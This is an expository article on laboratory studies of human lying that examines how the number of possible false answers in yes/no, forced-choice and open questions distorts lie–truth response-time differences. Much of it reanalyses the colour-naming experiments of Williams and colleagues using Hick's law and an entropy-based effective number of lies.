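# How the number of possible answers distorts the measurement of lying in open-ended and two-choice tasks

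## What experiments on lying measure, and how possible answers are counted

Experiments on lying compare how people behave when they answer falsely and when they answer truthfully. In a typical laboratory study, participants are told to lie in response to some questions and answer the rest truthfully, while a computer times each answer. Lies usually take longer. Psychologists interpret the delay as a sign of the mental effort that lying requires, and some hope to use it to catch liars. Researchers who test language models for lying similarly compare true and false outputs. In all of this work, the number of false answers a question allows can affect the size of the difference, even though that number has little to do with deceit.

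Suppose that an experimenter wants a woman with brown hair to lie about its colour. The question can take at least three forms.

| Question | Answers allowed (N) | True answers | Possible lies (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What colour is your hair?" | every hair colour she can name | 1 | all of those except brown |
| "Is your hair brown, black or blond?" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "Is your hair brown?" | 2 | 1 | 1 |

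She hides the same fact each time, but the number of ways to hide it changes. The *answer space* is the set of answers a task allows, and N is the number of answers in it. The *possible lies* (L) are the false answers a liar could give. "What colour is your hair?" is an *open question* because she has to produce the answer herself. The other two are *forced choices*, in which she has to pick an answer from a stated list. Yes/no and true/false questions are forced choices with two options.

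When the list contains exactly one true answer, L is N − 1. But a woman with red hair who must pick from brown, black and blond has three possible lies and no true answer, so an experimenter who writes one list for everybody has to check that everybody can answer it honestly. The open question has no list, so its L depends on how many colours come to mind and how finely the experimenter scores them. For example, there are three true answers if "chestnut" and "dark brown" count as true alongside "brown", but dozens of possible lies if every shade counts separately.

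N also sets the *chance level*, the share of correct answers expected from guessing. It is 1/N when all answers are equally likely, which is a half for the yes/no question and a third for the list of three.

### What subtracting truth times from lie times can show

The *lie–truth difference* is the mean of a measure on lie trials minus its mean on truth trials. If a participant takes an average of 900 milliseconds to answer when lying and 800 when telling the truth, the difference is 100 milliseconds. Much of the experimental work uses response time, though the measure could also be pupil size or the number of errors. *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception* (Brennan and Hutchison, 2025) defines response time as the time from the end of a question to the start of the answer.

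The reasoning behind the subtraction comes from the nineteenth-century Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders. If two tasks are alike except that one requires an extra mental operation, the difference between their times estimates how long that operation takes. In *Lying Takes Time*, a meta-analysis of response-time studies, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues apply this idea to deception. They subtract truth times from lie times, and the difference indicates the extra processing that lying needs.

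This comparison works only if the lie and truth trials are alike except for the lying. A *confound* is a factor that changes together with the one under study, so that nobody can tell which of them produced the result. Suchotzki and colleagues found a clear example while collecting studies. In an experiment that Langleben and colleagues published in 2005, participants answered "yes" on about one trial in ten, and only when telling the truth. They answered "no" on all the other trials, including every lie. Lying was therefore confounded with giving the more common response. The standardised lie–truth difference was −6.9, meaning that lies were very much *faster* than truths, and Suchotzki and colleagues excluded the experiment as an outlier.

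Readers can spot an imbalance of that kind in the method section. The number of possible lies is easier to miss, because a lie trial and a truth trial can use the same wording, cue and microphone but differ in how many answers are acceptable.

### From the question to the lie

To see where the number of possible answers could matter, we need to know what happens between hearing a question and answering it falsely. In *Cognitive mechanisms underlying lying to questions*, Walczyk, Roper and colleagues (2003) proposed a model whose two central processes are deciding to lie and then constructing a lie. It became known as the Activation-Decision-Construction Model, and its steps are described in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013).

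In the first step, *activation*, the question calls up the true answer from long-term memory, usually automatically, so the woman thinks "brown" whether or not she means to say it.

The next step is the *decision*. She considers the truth and the social situation and decides to lie, usually because lying serves her interests. A question tends to bring the true answer to mind, so she must then hold back "brown", which is called *truth suppression*. A well-practised truth is harder to suppress. Debey, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2015), in *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception*, start from this step in connecting the slowness of lies with response inhibition, the general ability to stop an action that is already under way.

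In *lie construction*, the liar finds or chooses a false answer to give before speaking. The answer has to be plausible and coherent. Liars alter the truth only slightly when they can, which makes the lie more believable and takes less effort.

In 2014 Walczyk and his co-workers turned the model into the Activation-Decision-Construction-Action Theory, which makes delivery a separate stage. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) summarise the changes in *An empirical test of the decision to lie component*. All four stages take place in working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. The liar now suppresses the truth while constructing the lie, so a measure of the whole construction stage includes truth suppression.

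A formula also describes the decision to lie. A person weighs each option by its expected value, which is the sum over outcomes of probability times gain or loss. The motivation to lie is the expected value of lying minus that of telling the truth. In an example from Masip and colleagues, an unfaithful husband gives confession a value of −4.6 and denial a value of 1.4 on a scale from −5 to 5. His motivation to lie is 1.4 − (−4.6) = 6, so he lies.

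The number of possible lies could in principle affect the decision to lie. Someone with several good lies available has a better chance of getting away with one, which would raise the expected value of lying. There is little evidence for this effect. Masip and colleagues gave 75 criminology students a questionnaire asking what they would do in ten hypothetical scenarios. The students' choices were related to the consequences they expected from telling the truth, but not to those they expected from lying. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, these results do not settle the question. The question hardly arises in most response-time experiments, because a cue tells participants when to lie and they do not have to decide.

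Activation and truth suppression concern the true answer, and adding more false answers does not obviously change either. The number of false answers therefore seems most likely to affect construction. A liar who has ruled out "yes" can only say "no" if that is the one possible lie, but has to choose when there are two or more.

Written as a sum, the model gives:

truth time = b + c(T)

lie time = b + d + s + f + c(L)

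Here b covers everything that both kinds of trial require, such as hearing the question, retrieving the truth and starting to speak. The decision to lie takes d, truth suppression takes s, and bringing any false answer to mind at all takes f. T is the number of true answers that would be acceptable. The remaining term, c, is the *choice cost*: the extra time taken because more than one answer would be acceptable, whether the answers are true or false. It is zero when only one answer will do. Subtraction then yields:

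lie–truth difference = d + s + f + c(L) − c(T)

The sum is a simplification. According to The Psychology Times' *New Findings in Dr. Walczyk's Deception Theory*, Walczyk and his co-authors say that the stages often run in parallel, and overlapping stages do not simply add up. The sum still shows the source of the problem. A question usually has one true answer, so T is 1 and c(T) is zero, but the experimenter sets the number of false answers by choosing the format, often without meaning to. Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) had participants name the colour of a square truthfully or falsely. Their paper, *Telling Lies*, describes the same asymmetry, in that fact or memory determines a truthful answer while a liar has to choose arbitrarily.

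A hypothetical study might find a lie–truth difference of 50 milliseconds with yes/no questions and 90 with a list of three answers. The extra 40 milliseconds are an *interaction*, the change in the lie–truth difference from one answer-space size to another. c(L) alone could produce this interaction, and truth-tellers might slow down just as much if they had to choose, so the interaction doesn't by itself show that deceiving is harder in the larger format.

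Truth-tellers can also be made to choose between answers. A woman who has visited several cities must pick one when told to name a city she has visited, just as she must when told to name a city falsely. A *matched-truth control* uses truth trials with several acceptable true answers, so that truth-tellers must choose as liars do. In the equation, these trials raise c(T) towards c(L), and the two terms cancel to the extent that they match.

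Honest answers can be slow for reasons other than choice. Walczyk and colleagues mention in their 2013 review that college students took longer to recall their real standardised test scores than to lie about them. When the truth is slow to retrieve, b is no longer the same for the truth and the lie, and the difference in response time can turn negative even if neither involves a choice.

### The answers that the standard tasks allow

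Most of what psychologists know about response times in lying comes from a few tasks, and nearly all of them have two responses.

Sean Spence and colleagues at the University of Sheffield designed the Sheffield Lie Test in 2001. It uses yes/no questions about everyday acts, such as whether the participant has made the bed today. According to *Sheffield Lie Test (SLT)*, a guide to the task from the software publisher Millisecond, Spence's participants first answered 36 such questions truthfully, then answered each one twice more, once when cued to lie and once when cued to tell the truth. Millisecond's current version has 40 questions, each asked twice, for 80 trials in random order. The expected answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half. N is 2 and L is 1. Every question acts as its own control, and "yes" should be a lie about as often as it is a truth, so the imbalance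 in the Langleben experiment should not arise.

The Concealed Information Test, also known as the Guilty Knowledge Test, measures whether a person recognizes particular information. In the response-time form that Suchotzki and colleagues describe, participants see an item they are hiding knowledge of among well-matched irrelevant items, and deny knowing any of them. Answering "no" is a lie for the critical item and true for the irrelevant ones, and the lie–truth difference is the response time for critical items minus the response time for irrelevant ones. Many versions add target items that require a "yes", so that participants can't just answer "no" every time without looking at the items. L is 1, and the lie and the truth are both the word "no".

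The number of possible answers is easy to miscount in the polygraph form. Walczyk and colleagues give the example of asking how a victim died, with "shot", "stabbed", "struck", "strangled" and "poisoned" as the alternatives. The examiner watches for arousal and the examinee need not answer at all, so the list does not give a liar four lies to choose from. The number of items still affects the chance level, since an innocent person to whom all five look equally likely will react most strongly to the real one about one time in five.

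In the Differentiation of Deception design, participants lie about one set of items and tell the truth about another. In the variant that Suchotzki and colleagues use as their example, people classify words as old (already seen) or new, and on lie trials they give the opposite answer. N is again 2, though the design does not require two answers. Because lies and truths concern different items, any difference between the two sets is another possible confound.

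Unlike the other tasks, the autobiographical Implicit Association Test doesn't let participants choose a lie, because the instructions fix the correct key for every statement. Participants sort statements with two keys. Some statements are clearly true or false at the time of the test ("I'm currently doing a computerized test"), and others describe two rival events, such as robbing a bank and being at the movies. In one block, true statements share a key with statements about the robbery, and in the other they share a key with statements about the movies. A robber who wants to hide the robbery should be slower when statements about it share a key with false statements, and researchers treat that block as the deceptive one.

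Open questions vary widely. Brennan and Hutchison used 64 autobiographical questions with answers of one or two words, such as "What is your dream car?" Participants first filled in the questionnaire truthfully. An experimenter later read some of the questions aloud, each after a cue reading "Truth" or "Lie", and a microphone detected the start of the reply. For the dream car question, L is every other car the participant can think of.

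In interviews, the number of possible answers can change sharply from one question to the next. Walczyk and colleagues report a study in which Vrij and colleagues interviewed pairs of people who had eaten lunch together, or claimed they had. One unexpected question was about the colour of a shirt, so a liar could name any shirt colour. Another was who had arrived first, which a pair could answer only with one of their two names or perhaps "we came together". When an interviewee tells a story or draws the restaurant, nobody can list all the possible lies.

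The labels "open-ended" and "closed-ended" don't reliably indicate L, so studies should be compared by counting the possible answers. Walczyk (2003) counts a question as open-ended if it elicits more than two possible answers, which would include "brown, black or blond?" The 2013 review from the same laboratory divides lie-detection techniques into closed-ended and open-ended ones, and classes both short answers and keystrokes as closed-ended. "What is your dream car?" is therefore open-ended by the first definition and closed-ended by the second.

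### Nominal and effective numbers of lies

L weights all possible lies equally, but liars favour some over others. Few people asked for a false hair colour will say "green". If nearly everybody gives the same lie, a task with a hundred possible lies may require little more choosing than a yes/no question.

The *effective number of lies* takes these preferences into account. It starts from entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of how unpredictable a set of outcomes is. If pᵢ is the share of lies that fall on answer i, then

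H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

effective number of lies = 2^H

with H in bits. When people spread their lies evenly over all L answers, the effective number equals L. When everyone tells the same lie, H is 0 and the effective number is 1. In between it is below L, and the more so the more strongly people favour some lies over others.

Suppose a task has 100 possible lies, and people give one of them 90% of the time and split the other 10% equally among the remaining 99. The common lie contributes 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.14 bits, to the entropy. Each rare lie has a share of 0.1/99, about one in 990, and log₂ 990 is about 9.95, so the rare lies together contribute 0.1 × 9.95, or about 1.00 bits. The entropy is therefore about 1.13 bits, and the effective number of lies is 2^1.13, or about 2.2. The task has fifty times as many possible lies as a list of two, but its effective size is about the same.

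Estimating the effective number of answers requires a pilot sample. The researcher recruits people like the eventual participants, asks them the same question under the same time pressure, with the same instruction to lie, and tallies their answers. Suppose 40 people with brown hair lie about their hair colour, and 20 say blond, 12 black, 6 red and 2 grey. The shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the entropy is 1.65 bits and the effective number is about 3.1.

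Lies have to be tallied separately for each true answer. Williams and colleagues report that in a block with three colours, 33% of participants' lies were "red", 35% "blue" and 31% "green". Entering these shares directly into the formula gives an effective number of about 3. But participants had only two lies available on each trial, because the third colour was the true colour of the square on the screen. The correct maximum is therefore 2, and only a tally by square colour would show how close participants came to it.

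Small samples also make the estimate too low, because they often miss rare lies. A standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, where K is the number of different lies in the sample and n is the number of answers. For the hair pilot, this adds 0.05 bits and raises the effective number from 3.1 to about 3.3.

The correction helps much less when there is a long tail of rare lies. In the task with 100 possible lies, a typical sample of 40 would contain the favourite 36 times and four different rare lies once each. That gives an effective number of 1.6, or 1.7 after correction, but the true value is 2.2. Almost nine tenths of the entropy in that task comes from the rare lies, each of which would be missing from most pilots. If many answers appear only once in the tally, the researcher needs a larger pilot or should report that the estimate is probably too low.

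A pilot that asks each person once measures how much answers vary across people, but the effect of having to choose arises within each person, and a larger sample would not fix this mismatch. If half the sample would only ever think of "blond" and the other half only of "black", the effective number is 2 although nobody chose between answers. Conversely, everyone might weigh three colours and settle on the same one, which would give an effective number of 1 despite the choosing involved. Asking the same person repeatedly would come closer to measuring individual choice, but the lie would then become a habit. The effective number is best treated only as a better guess than L at how much choice a task demands.

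Plausibility is one of two things that shrink L, the set of possible lies, in practice. A lie has to suit the listener and what the listener already knows, and liars who stay close to the truth have few answers to choose from. According to The Psychology Times, Walczyk holds that people strongly inhibit implausible deceptions. Williams and colleagues found a compatible result in one of their colour experiments, where participants who could not use one of two lies behaved as if only the other existed. A researcher who builds L from a dictionary of colour words will therefore overstate how many lies people can choose from.

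The other is rehearsal. Walczyk and his co-workers revised their model to allow for prepared lies, so that a person remembers to lie instead of deciding to, and recalls the lie instead of constructing it, then adjusts it slightly to fit the situation. For someone who has rehearsed, the effective number of possible answers is close to 1, however open the question. Polygraph examiners who go through their questions with the examinee beforehand give a liar the chance to rehearse, and Walczyk and colleagues use this to explain why answers in those tests usually take less than a second. A pilot study will not reveal rehearsal, because ten people with ten different prepared lies give the same spread of answers as ten people choosing freely. The simplest safeguard is to withhold the questions until the test begins and to ask participants afterwards whether they had an answer ready.

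## How having more possible lies slows the liar

If choosing among false answers takes time, lies should get slower when a task offers more possible false answers, but truths should not. Williams and colleagues tested this in five experiments at Cardiff University. A coloured square appeared on a screen, and the participant said either its real colour or a different one. The experimenters varied the number of possible colours, which let them control exactly how many lies were possible without changing the question.

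Trials usually began with the word TRUTH or LIE. The participant pressed T or L to show that they had understood, and then the square appeared. Response time ran from the square's appearance until a microphone detected the participant's voice. Participants knew whether to lie before timing began, so the decision to lie should add little to the measured time. Williams and colleagues excluded errors and any response time longer than two seconds.

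Participants had nobody to deceive and nothing to gain by lying, so the task is a poor imitation of an interrogation. But it avoids a problem in more realistic studies, where changing the number of possible answers usually means changing the question too.

### Lying when only one lie is available

Experiments 1 and 2 give a baseline with no choice between lies, because the squares were either red or blue and anyone lying about a red square had to say "blue". In Experiment 1, 19 students took an average of 823 milliseconds to lie on instruction and 759 to tell the truth, a difference of 64. The 22 students in Experiment 2 averaged 763 and 669, a difference of 94.

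Williams and colleagues attribute this remaining difference to truth suppression. This is plausible, especially since participants could see the square while they lied about it, which probably made its colour harder to suppress. But in the sum from the previous section, the baseline measures s + f, which also includes the time to find any false answer at all, and these two experiments do not separate the two terms.

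On other trials the screen showed the word CHOICE, and participants decided for themselves whether to lie. The lie–truth difference fell to 3 milliseconds in Experiment 1 and 62 in Experiment 2, mainly because truths became slower. Freely chosen truths took 95 milliseconds longer than instructed truths in Experiment 1 and 39 longer in Experiment 2, while lies slowed by only 34 and 7. Participants also made more mistakes after choosing the truth than after choosing to lie (7.9% against 2.0% in Experiment 1). Some may have forgotten which they had picked, so Experiment 2 added a reminder on the screen, and the pattern became weaker but did not disappear.

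Williams and colleagues suggest that a person deciding whether to lie about a red square has both "red" and "blue" in mind, so even a truth-teller has an answer to suppress. This explanation doesn't quite fit the timing, because participants chose whether to lie before they saw the square, so they could not yet know which colour would be the lie. Still, the result shows that a lie–truth difference can shrink because truth-tellers have more to do. A matched-truth control relies on the same principle, but it lets truth-tellers choose which answer to give, not whether to lie.

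### From one possible lie to two

Experiment 3 compared two colours with three. Thirty-six students did a block of trials with each number of colours, half starting with two and half with three, and the screen always told them whether to lie. With red and green squares, a student lying about a red square had to say "green", but with blue squares added, the student could also say "blue".

| Colours | Possible lies | Truth (ms) | Lie (ms) | Lie–truth difference (ms) |
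|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 813 | 866 | 53 |
| Three | 2 | 808 | 937 | 129 |

Lies took 129 milliseconds longer than truths with three colours and 53 milliseconds longer with two, an interaction of 76 milliseconds. The published test statistics imply a 95% interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of about 49 to 104 milliseconds. Nearly all of the interaction comes from lies, which took 71 milliseconds longer with three colours than with two. Truths were 5 milliseconds faster with three, a difference well within chance. Participants got 2.7% of lies wrong with three colours and 2.1% with two, so they weren't slowing down to be more accurate.

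The lie–truth difference was 129 milliseconds in the three-colour block but 53 milliseconds when participants had one possible lie. A researcher who ran only the three-colour block might well attribute the whole 129 milliseconds to deceiving. Walczyk's group had earlier found the reverse pattern, a larger difference for yes/no questions than for open ones, but their questions also differed in content.

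Experiment 5 produced a similar result with a different design. Thirty students saw red, green and blue squares, but each had one colour that they could not use as a lie. If that colour was red, a participant could lie about a red square by saying "green" or "blue", but could lie about a green square only by saying "blue". Both kinds of trial came in random order and used the same three colours, so differences between blocks cannot explain the result.

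Lies took 860 milliseconds when only one lie was possible and 910 when two were. Truths about the same squares took 775 and 763 milliseconds, respectively. Lies therefore took 86 milliseconds longer than truths with one possible lie and 147 longer with two. The interaction, which is the difference between those two figures, is 61 milliseconds, close to the 76 in Experiment 3.

Williams and colleagues designed this experiment to find out how liars deal with implausible lies, using the forbidden colour to represent a lie that nobody would believe. Lies were faster on the restricted trials, whereas they should have been slower if liars had to think of "red" and then reject it. Williams and colleagues conclude that people discard unusable lies before they start choosing. They caution that the same colour was forbidden for 408 trials, and that someone facing an unexpected question may find it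 much harder to judge which lies are plausible.

One sentence in the article's results section states that the lie–truth difference was larger when a lie was forbidden, but the means show the opposite. The sentence is almost certainly a mistake, because Williams's doctoral thesis, *Lies and Cognition* (2012), includes the same five experiments and gives identical means without that sentence.

Participants got 4.0% of lies wrong when they had one possible lie and 2.7% when they had two. Because they also answered faster with one possible lie, they may have been trading accuracy for speed, in which case part of the 49-millisecond gain would have nothing to do with choice. However, trials with one possible lie also had twice as many possible wrong answers, so more errors would be expected even if participants were equally careful. When red is forbidden, a liar who sees a green square can go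 wrong by saying "green" or "red", while one who sees a red square can go wrong only by saying "red". Knowing which wrong colours participants said would help to decide between these explanations, but Williams and colleagues do not report this.

### Why the truths did not slow down

It may seem odd that a third colour made no difference to truth-tellers, who also had more possible squares to deal with. One of the oldest findings about response times suggests that they should have slowed as well. In the early 1950s the British psychologist William Edmund Hick sat people in front of ten lamps, each paired with its own key, and timed how long they took to press the right key when a lamp came on. From such experiments he derived what became known as *Hick's law*:

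time = k × log₂(n + 1)

where n is the number of equally likely options and k is a constant that the researcher estimates from the data. Time rises with the number of options but more and more slowly, so going from two options to four costs about as much as going from four to eight. The American psychologist Ray Hyman extended the law to options that are not equally likely by replacing the logarithm with entropy, the same H that defines the effective number of lies.

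One exception to the law fits this task. When people name something familiar, the number of alternatives has little or no effect on their response time. An adult has called red things "red" for years, so seeing the square is enough to bring up the word, no matter how many other colors are possible. Hyman's participants also answered aloud, but they had to use names he had given to lights, and their times rose with the number of alternatives.

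Both truths and lies would therefore probably slow down if participants had to answer with a newly learned code, such as a different key for each colour. If both slowed equally, the lie–truth difference would not change, but a researcher who looked only at lie times would wrongly attribute the slowing to lying.

Truths should also slow in a matched-truth control, but Experiment 3 did not include one, and its truth-tellers always had a single acceptable answer. Their flat response times show that a wider range of squares doesn't slow colour naming by much, but they don't show whether truth-tellers would be as slow as liars if they also had to choose among several answers.

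### What a third or fourth lie adds

A researcher who compares a list of three answers with an open question needs to know how the liar's delay changes as the number of possible lies rises above two. There are at least three possibilities.

A *fixed delay* occurs whenever the liar has a choice of lies, and is the same however many there are. A *linear delay* would occur if liars checked every possible lie in turn, with each one adding the same amount of time. A *logarithmic delay* would follow Hick's law, growing by the same amount each time the number of possible lies doubled. Applying Hick's law to lies is an analogy that may be wrong, because Hick's participants had one right answer on each trial and a liar has several acceptable ones.

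In Experiment 4, Williams and colleagues compared three colours (two possible lies) with four (three possible lies). The 32 students took 875 milliseconds to lie with three colours and 888 with four. They took 729 and 726 milliseconds to tell the truth, so lying took 146 milliseconds longer with three colours and 162 longer with four. The 16-millisecond increase in this difference was not significant, and Williams and colleagues conclude that having to choose at all slows the liar, rather than having to evaluate each possible lie.

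The published means allow a more exact test, which Williams and colleagues did not carry out. If going from one possible lie to two adds 71 milliseconds, the figure from Experiment 3, the linear rule predicts that a third will add another 71. The logarithmic rule predicts an increase of 71 × (log₂ 3 − log₂ 2), or about 42 milliseconds, and the fixed rule predicts no increase. The observed increase in lie times was 13 milliseconds, with a reported interval from −32 to 58. That interval excludes 71 but includes 42 and 0. It also includes the increase of about 51 milliseconds predicted by Hick's own version of the formula, with the added 1.

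This calculation treats 71 as exact, but it came from a different group of students and has its own interval, roughly 30 to 112. With both uncertainties included, lie times alone are barely consistent with the linear rule. Lie–truth differences provide a stronger test because they cancel out each person's general speed. By that measure, a second possible lie added 76 milliseconds in Experiment 3, and a third added 16 in Experiment 4. The gap of 60 milliseconds has an interval of about 10 to 110, which excludes zero, so the linear rule fails.

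This result rules out the idea that liars check every possible lie before speaking, but they might still go through the lies one at a time and stop at the first that will do. Any colour except the true one would do in this task, so such a liar would stop equally early with three possible lies or thirty. But then adding a second possible lie should not have slowed the liar either, and something else would have to explain the 71-millisecond delay.

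Williams and colleagues support their conclusion with a power calculation, which estimates how often an experiment would detect an effect of a given size. They report a 99% chance of detecting an interaction as large as the one "in Experiment 2", which they give as an effect size of 0.26. But Experiment 2 did not vary the number of lies, and its interaction had an effect size of 0.22. The 0.26 matches the effect size for the slowing of lies in Experiment 3, where the interaction was much larger, at 0.48. With 32 people, the usual formula gives a power of about 90% for an effect of 0.26 and more than 99% for an effect of 0.48.

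The mislabelled figure matters little, because by either calculation the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one. But only the linear rule predicts a second effect of that size. If the logarithmic rule were true, the experiment would have had only about an even chance of a significant result, so the lack of one is weak evidence for a fixed delay over one that grows logarithmically.

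Williams's thesis includes an analysis that did not appear in the article. In a chapter on switching between lying and telling the truth, Williams divides the lies from Experiment 4 by whether the previous trial was a lie or a truth. The four-colour lies average 877 and 846 milliseconds in the two groups. The groups have nearly equal numbers of trials, so the overall mean should be about 861, but the article and an earlier chapter of the thesis both give 888. The thesis does not explain the difference. If 861 is right, lies were slightly faster with four colours than with three, which would also count against the logarithmic rule.

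The other evidence comes from two priming experiments. On two-thirds of the trials, participants saw a *prime*, a colour word that could influence their response, for a fraction of a second before the square. Experiment 7 used three colours, which left two possible lies, and Experiment 8 used five, which left four. On trials without a prime, the lie–truth difference was 103 milliseconds with two possible lies (19 people) and 98 with four (21 people). The following table compares these results with the three rules.

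| | Second lie | Third lie | From two lies to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost predicts | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic cost predicts | 71 | 42 | 71 |
| Linear cost predicts | 71 | 71 | 142 |
| Observed (95% interval) | 71 (30 to 112) | 13 (−32 to 58) | −5 (−58 to 48) |

*All figures are in milliseconds. The first column sets the size of the cost, so only the other two test the rules. The last column compares lie–truth differences between two groups of people; the others compare lie times within a group.*

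The last column supports a fixed delay and is evidence against the logarithmic rule even after allowing for the uncertainty in the 71. However, Williams removed 428 trials as outliers in Experiment 8 and only 67 in Experiment 7, using the same two-second limit. The thesis does not report how many of the 428 were lies. If people sometimes took more than two seconds to choose among four lies, the limit would have removed the trials that showed the extra delay.

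Comparisons between groups are also noisy. With two possible lies and much the same task, the lie–truth difference was 129 milliseconds in Experiment 3, 146 in Experiment 4, 147 in Experiment 5 and 103 in Experiment 7. In Experiment 6, which studied switching, it was about 185. So a difference of 30 or 40 milliseconds between two studies is no reason to think that their answer spaces had different effects.

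Favourite lies are a less likely explanation for the flat results. Participants in Experiment 8 preferred red, green and blue to yellow and purple, but preferences that strong would lower the effective number of lies only from 4 to about 3.8. As with the hair-colour pilot, averages across people can hide stronger individual habits. Ruling those out would require data on each person's lies for each colour of square.

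The evidence so far best fits a fixed delay. A delay that grows logarithmically with the number of possible lies remains possible, and one that grows linearly looks unlikely. But this evidence comes from tasks in which participants knew every possible lie in advance and used the same few words repeatedly. Williams and colleagues say that lie times might still rise with more than three options. Someone answering an open question must first think of some false answers, and the time this takes could depend on factors that tasks with a fixed list of colours don't test.

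### A choice added or a swap lost

The slowdown from one possible lie to two has another possible explanation. When the squares are only red or green, the lie for each colour is always the name of the other. After a few dozen trials, participants may have learned to go straight from a red square to the word "green" whenever the cue was LIE, without looking for a false answer. Adding a third colour in Experiment 3 gave participants a choice of lies, but it also removed this shortcut, because a red square no longer had only one false answer.

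This account explains the other experiments just as well. Neither three nor four colours allow a swap, so adding the fourth colour in Experiment 4 removed no shortcut. In Experiment 5, forbidding red as a lie let people swap green and blue, and they lied quickly about those squares. The apparent fixed delay from choosing could be partly or even entirely due to losing the swap. In the sum, f would be smaller when a rule supplies the lie, and the 71 milliseconds would include a rise in f as well as c(L).

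The thesis contains a hint that the swap played a part. Williams splits the lies from Experiment 3 in the same way as those from Experiment 4, and here the averages agree with the article. After another lie, participants took 830 milliseconds to lie with two colours and 928 with three. After a truth, they took 900 and 947. Having a second possible lie therefore added 98 milliseconds when people had just lied and 47 when they had just told the truth. That makes sense if the swap was still fresh from the previous lie, since it would speed up the next lie only in the two-colour block.

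This is only a hint, because truths showed a similar pattern. Repeating the same kind of answer saved truth-tellers 118 milliseconds with two colours and 82 with three, and this pattern did not differ significantly between truths and lies. The swap could also explain the pattern in truths, since "say what you see" and "say the other one" are opposites when there are two colours, and changing from one to the other may be especially hard. Williams prefers a different explanation, in which the time spent choosing between lies hides the time spent switching.

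Research on how people build lies further supports the idea of a swap. In *Lying relies on the truth*, Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere tested whether liars use the true answer to work out the false one. They took the idea from an earlier experiment by Seymour that didn't involve lying. Participants saw the name of a season printed in a colour associated with a season, such as yellow for summer, and had to name the opposite of the season the colour stood for. They found it easier to say "winter" when the yellow word was SUMMER than when it was WINTER, although "winter" was the correct response. Apparently they first thought of summer and then reversed it.

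Debey and colleagues looked for the same effect in the Sheffield Lie Test. Students at Ghent University answered yes/no questions, such as whether they were students, by pressing a key. The colour of one word in the question told them whether to lie. Above and below that word they saw YES, NO or a row of hash signs, which they were supposed to ignore. People lied faster and more accurately when the extra words gave the true answer than when they gave the lie. If the truth only got in a liar's way, seeing it on the screen should have made lying harder. In a second experiment the extra words gave the true answer more often, which encouraged people to use them, and the effect grew.

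The experiments allowed only one possible lie on every trial, so they don't show what happens when there are more. They do suggest why the step from one lie to two might be special. A liar can work out a single possible lie from the truth alone, but when there are several, the truth only helps the liar know what to avoid or where to start looking. This fits self-reports that Walczyk and his co-workers collected in 2003, which Debey and colleagues cite. For yes/no questions, 76% of participants said they lied by giving the opposite of the truth. For open questions, 70% said they used the truth as a cue to information from which to create a lie. Debey and colleagues warn that such reports may reflect what people believe about lying and not what they do.

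Experiment 7 in the thesis, which had fewer possible lies than Experiment 8, found a loosely similar pattern. When the prime stayed on screen long enough to be fairly visible, people took 804 milliseconds to lie after seeing the name of the true colour and 845 after seeing the name of a colour they could have used as the lie. In Experiment 8, with four possible lies, both averages were 793. This fits the idea that the truth helps most when there are few lies to derive from it, but Williams compared each kind of prime only with no prime, not with the other kind.

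Other results from the priming experiments suggest that choosing a lie takes time. With four possible lies, participants used the suggested colour on about 40% of lie trials after the more visible prime, compared with 25% expected by chance. They were also about 30 milliseconds faster when they used it, as if they had less choosing left to do. With two possible lies, they followed the more visible prime no more often than chance, and were 56 milliseconds slower when they did. Williams suggests that people first took the prime for the truth and had to overcome that impression before using it, which was worth the effort only when there were many lies to choose from. She arrived at this explanation after seeing both results. Participants also decided for themselves when to follow the prime, so those trials may have differed from the rest in other ways.

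Practice doesn't remove the extra time lying takes in a task with two possible lies, at least not quickly. In Experiment 6, 18 students did 208 trials with three colours. Lies took about 201 milliseconds longer than truths in the first half and about 175 longer in the second, a drop that was not significant. If people had gradually settled on a fixed lie for each colour, the difference should have moved towards the much smaller values found with two colours.

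Someone who only wants to know how much a change of question format slows liars may not need to know whether the cause is choosing between lies or losing the swap. Yes/no questions also have a swap, since "say the opposite" works for all of them without practice, and open questions remove it. But the cause does matter to anyone who interprets the 71 milliseconds as the time added by choosing between lies. Supporting that interpretation requires a comparison task with only one possible lie, which changes from trial to trial so that participants have no swap to learn.

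## Why comparing open and yes/no questions does not isolate the number of answers

An older and easier way to vary the number of possible lies is to ask people both yes/no and open questions and compare the lie–truth differences. Walczyk's laboratory at Louisiana Tech University has used both kinds since 2003. Its early results showed a larger difference for yes/no questions. A later result showed a larger difference for open questions, which agrees with the colour-naming experiments, where the difference was larger when more lies were possible. We can't infer the effect of the number of answers from either pattern, because changing a question's format almost always changes the question in several other ways.

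### Walczyk's studies with both formats

In their first experiment of 2003, Walczyk and colleagues randomly assigned 92 adults to answer personal questions either truthfully or falsely. The liars took longer, which the researchers attributed to constructing the lie. In a second experiment with 121 adults, one group told the truth, one lied, and a third lied only when a question touched on sensitive information. The third group, who had to decide for themselves whether a question called for a lie, took longer still, and the difference was reliable on the open questions.

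The time needed to decide whether to lie depended on the question format, which is odd because people make that decision before they search for a lie. The open questions may have covered subjects whose sensitivity was harder to judge.

Walczyk, Griffith and colleagues (2013) summarise the two studies that followed in *Eye Movements and Other Cognitive Cues to Rehearsed and Unrehearsed Deception*. In the 2005 study, people answered questions about various parts of their lives, and again both lying and deciding to lie added to the mental effort. In the 2009 study, people had more trouble lying about well-practised truths than about facts they had only recently learned. Raw response times did not separate liars from truth-tellers, but times adjusted for each person's usual speed did.

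According to Williams and colleagues, earlier papers had claimed that yes/no questions were better indicators of deceit because the lie–truth difference was larger for them than for open questions. But participants told Walczyk's group in 2003 that reversing a "yes" or "no" was easier than finding a plausible answer to an open question.

In one experiment that Williams and colleagues discuss, lies took longer for open questions than for yes/no questions, as one would expect if choosing a lie takes time. But truths slowed by even more, so the difference in response time between lies and truths shrank.

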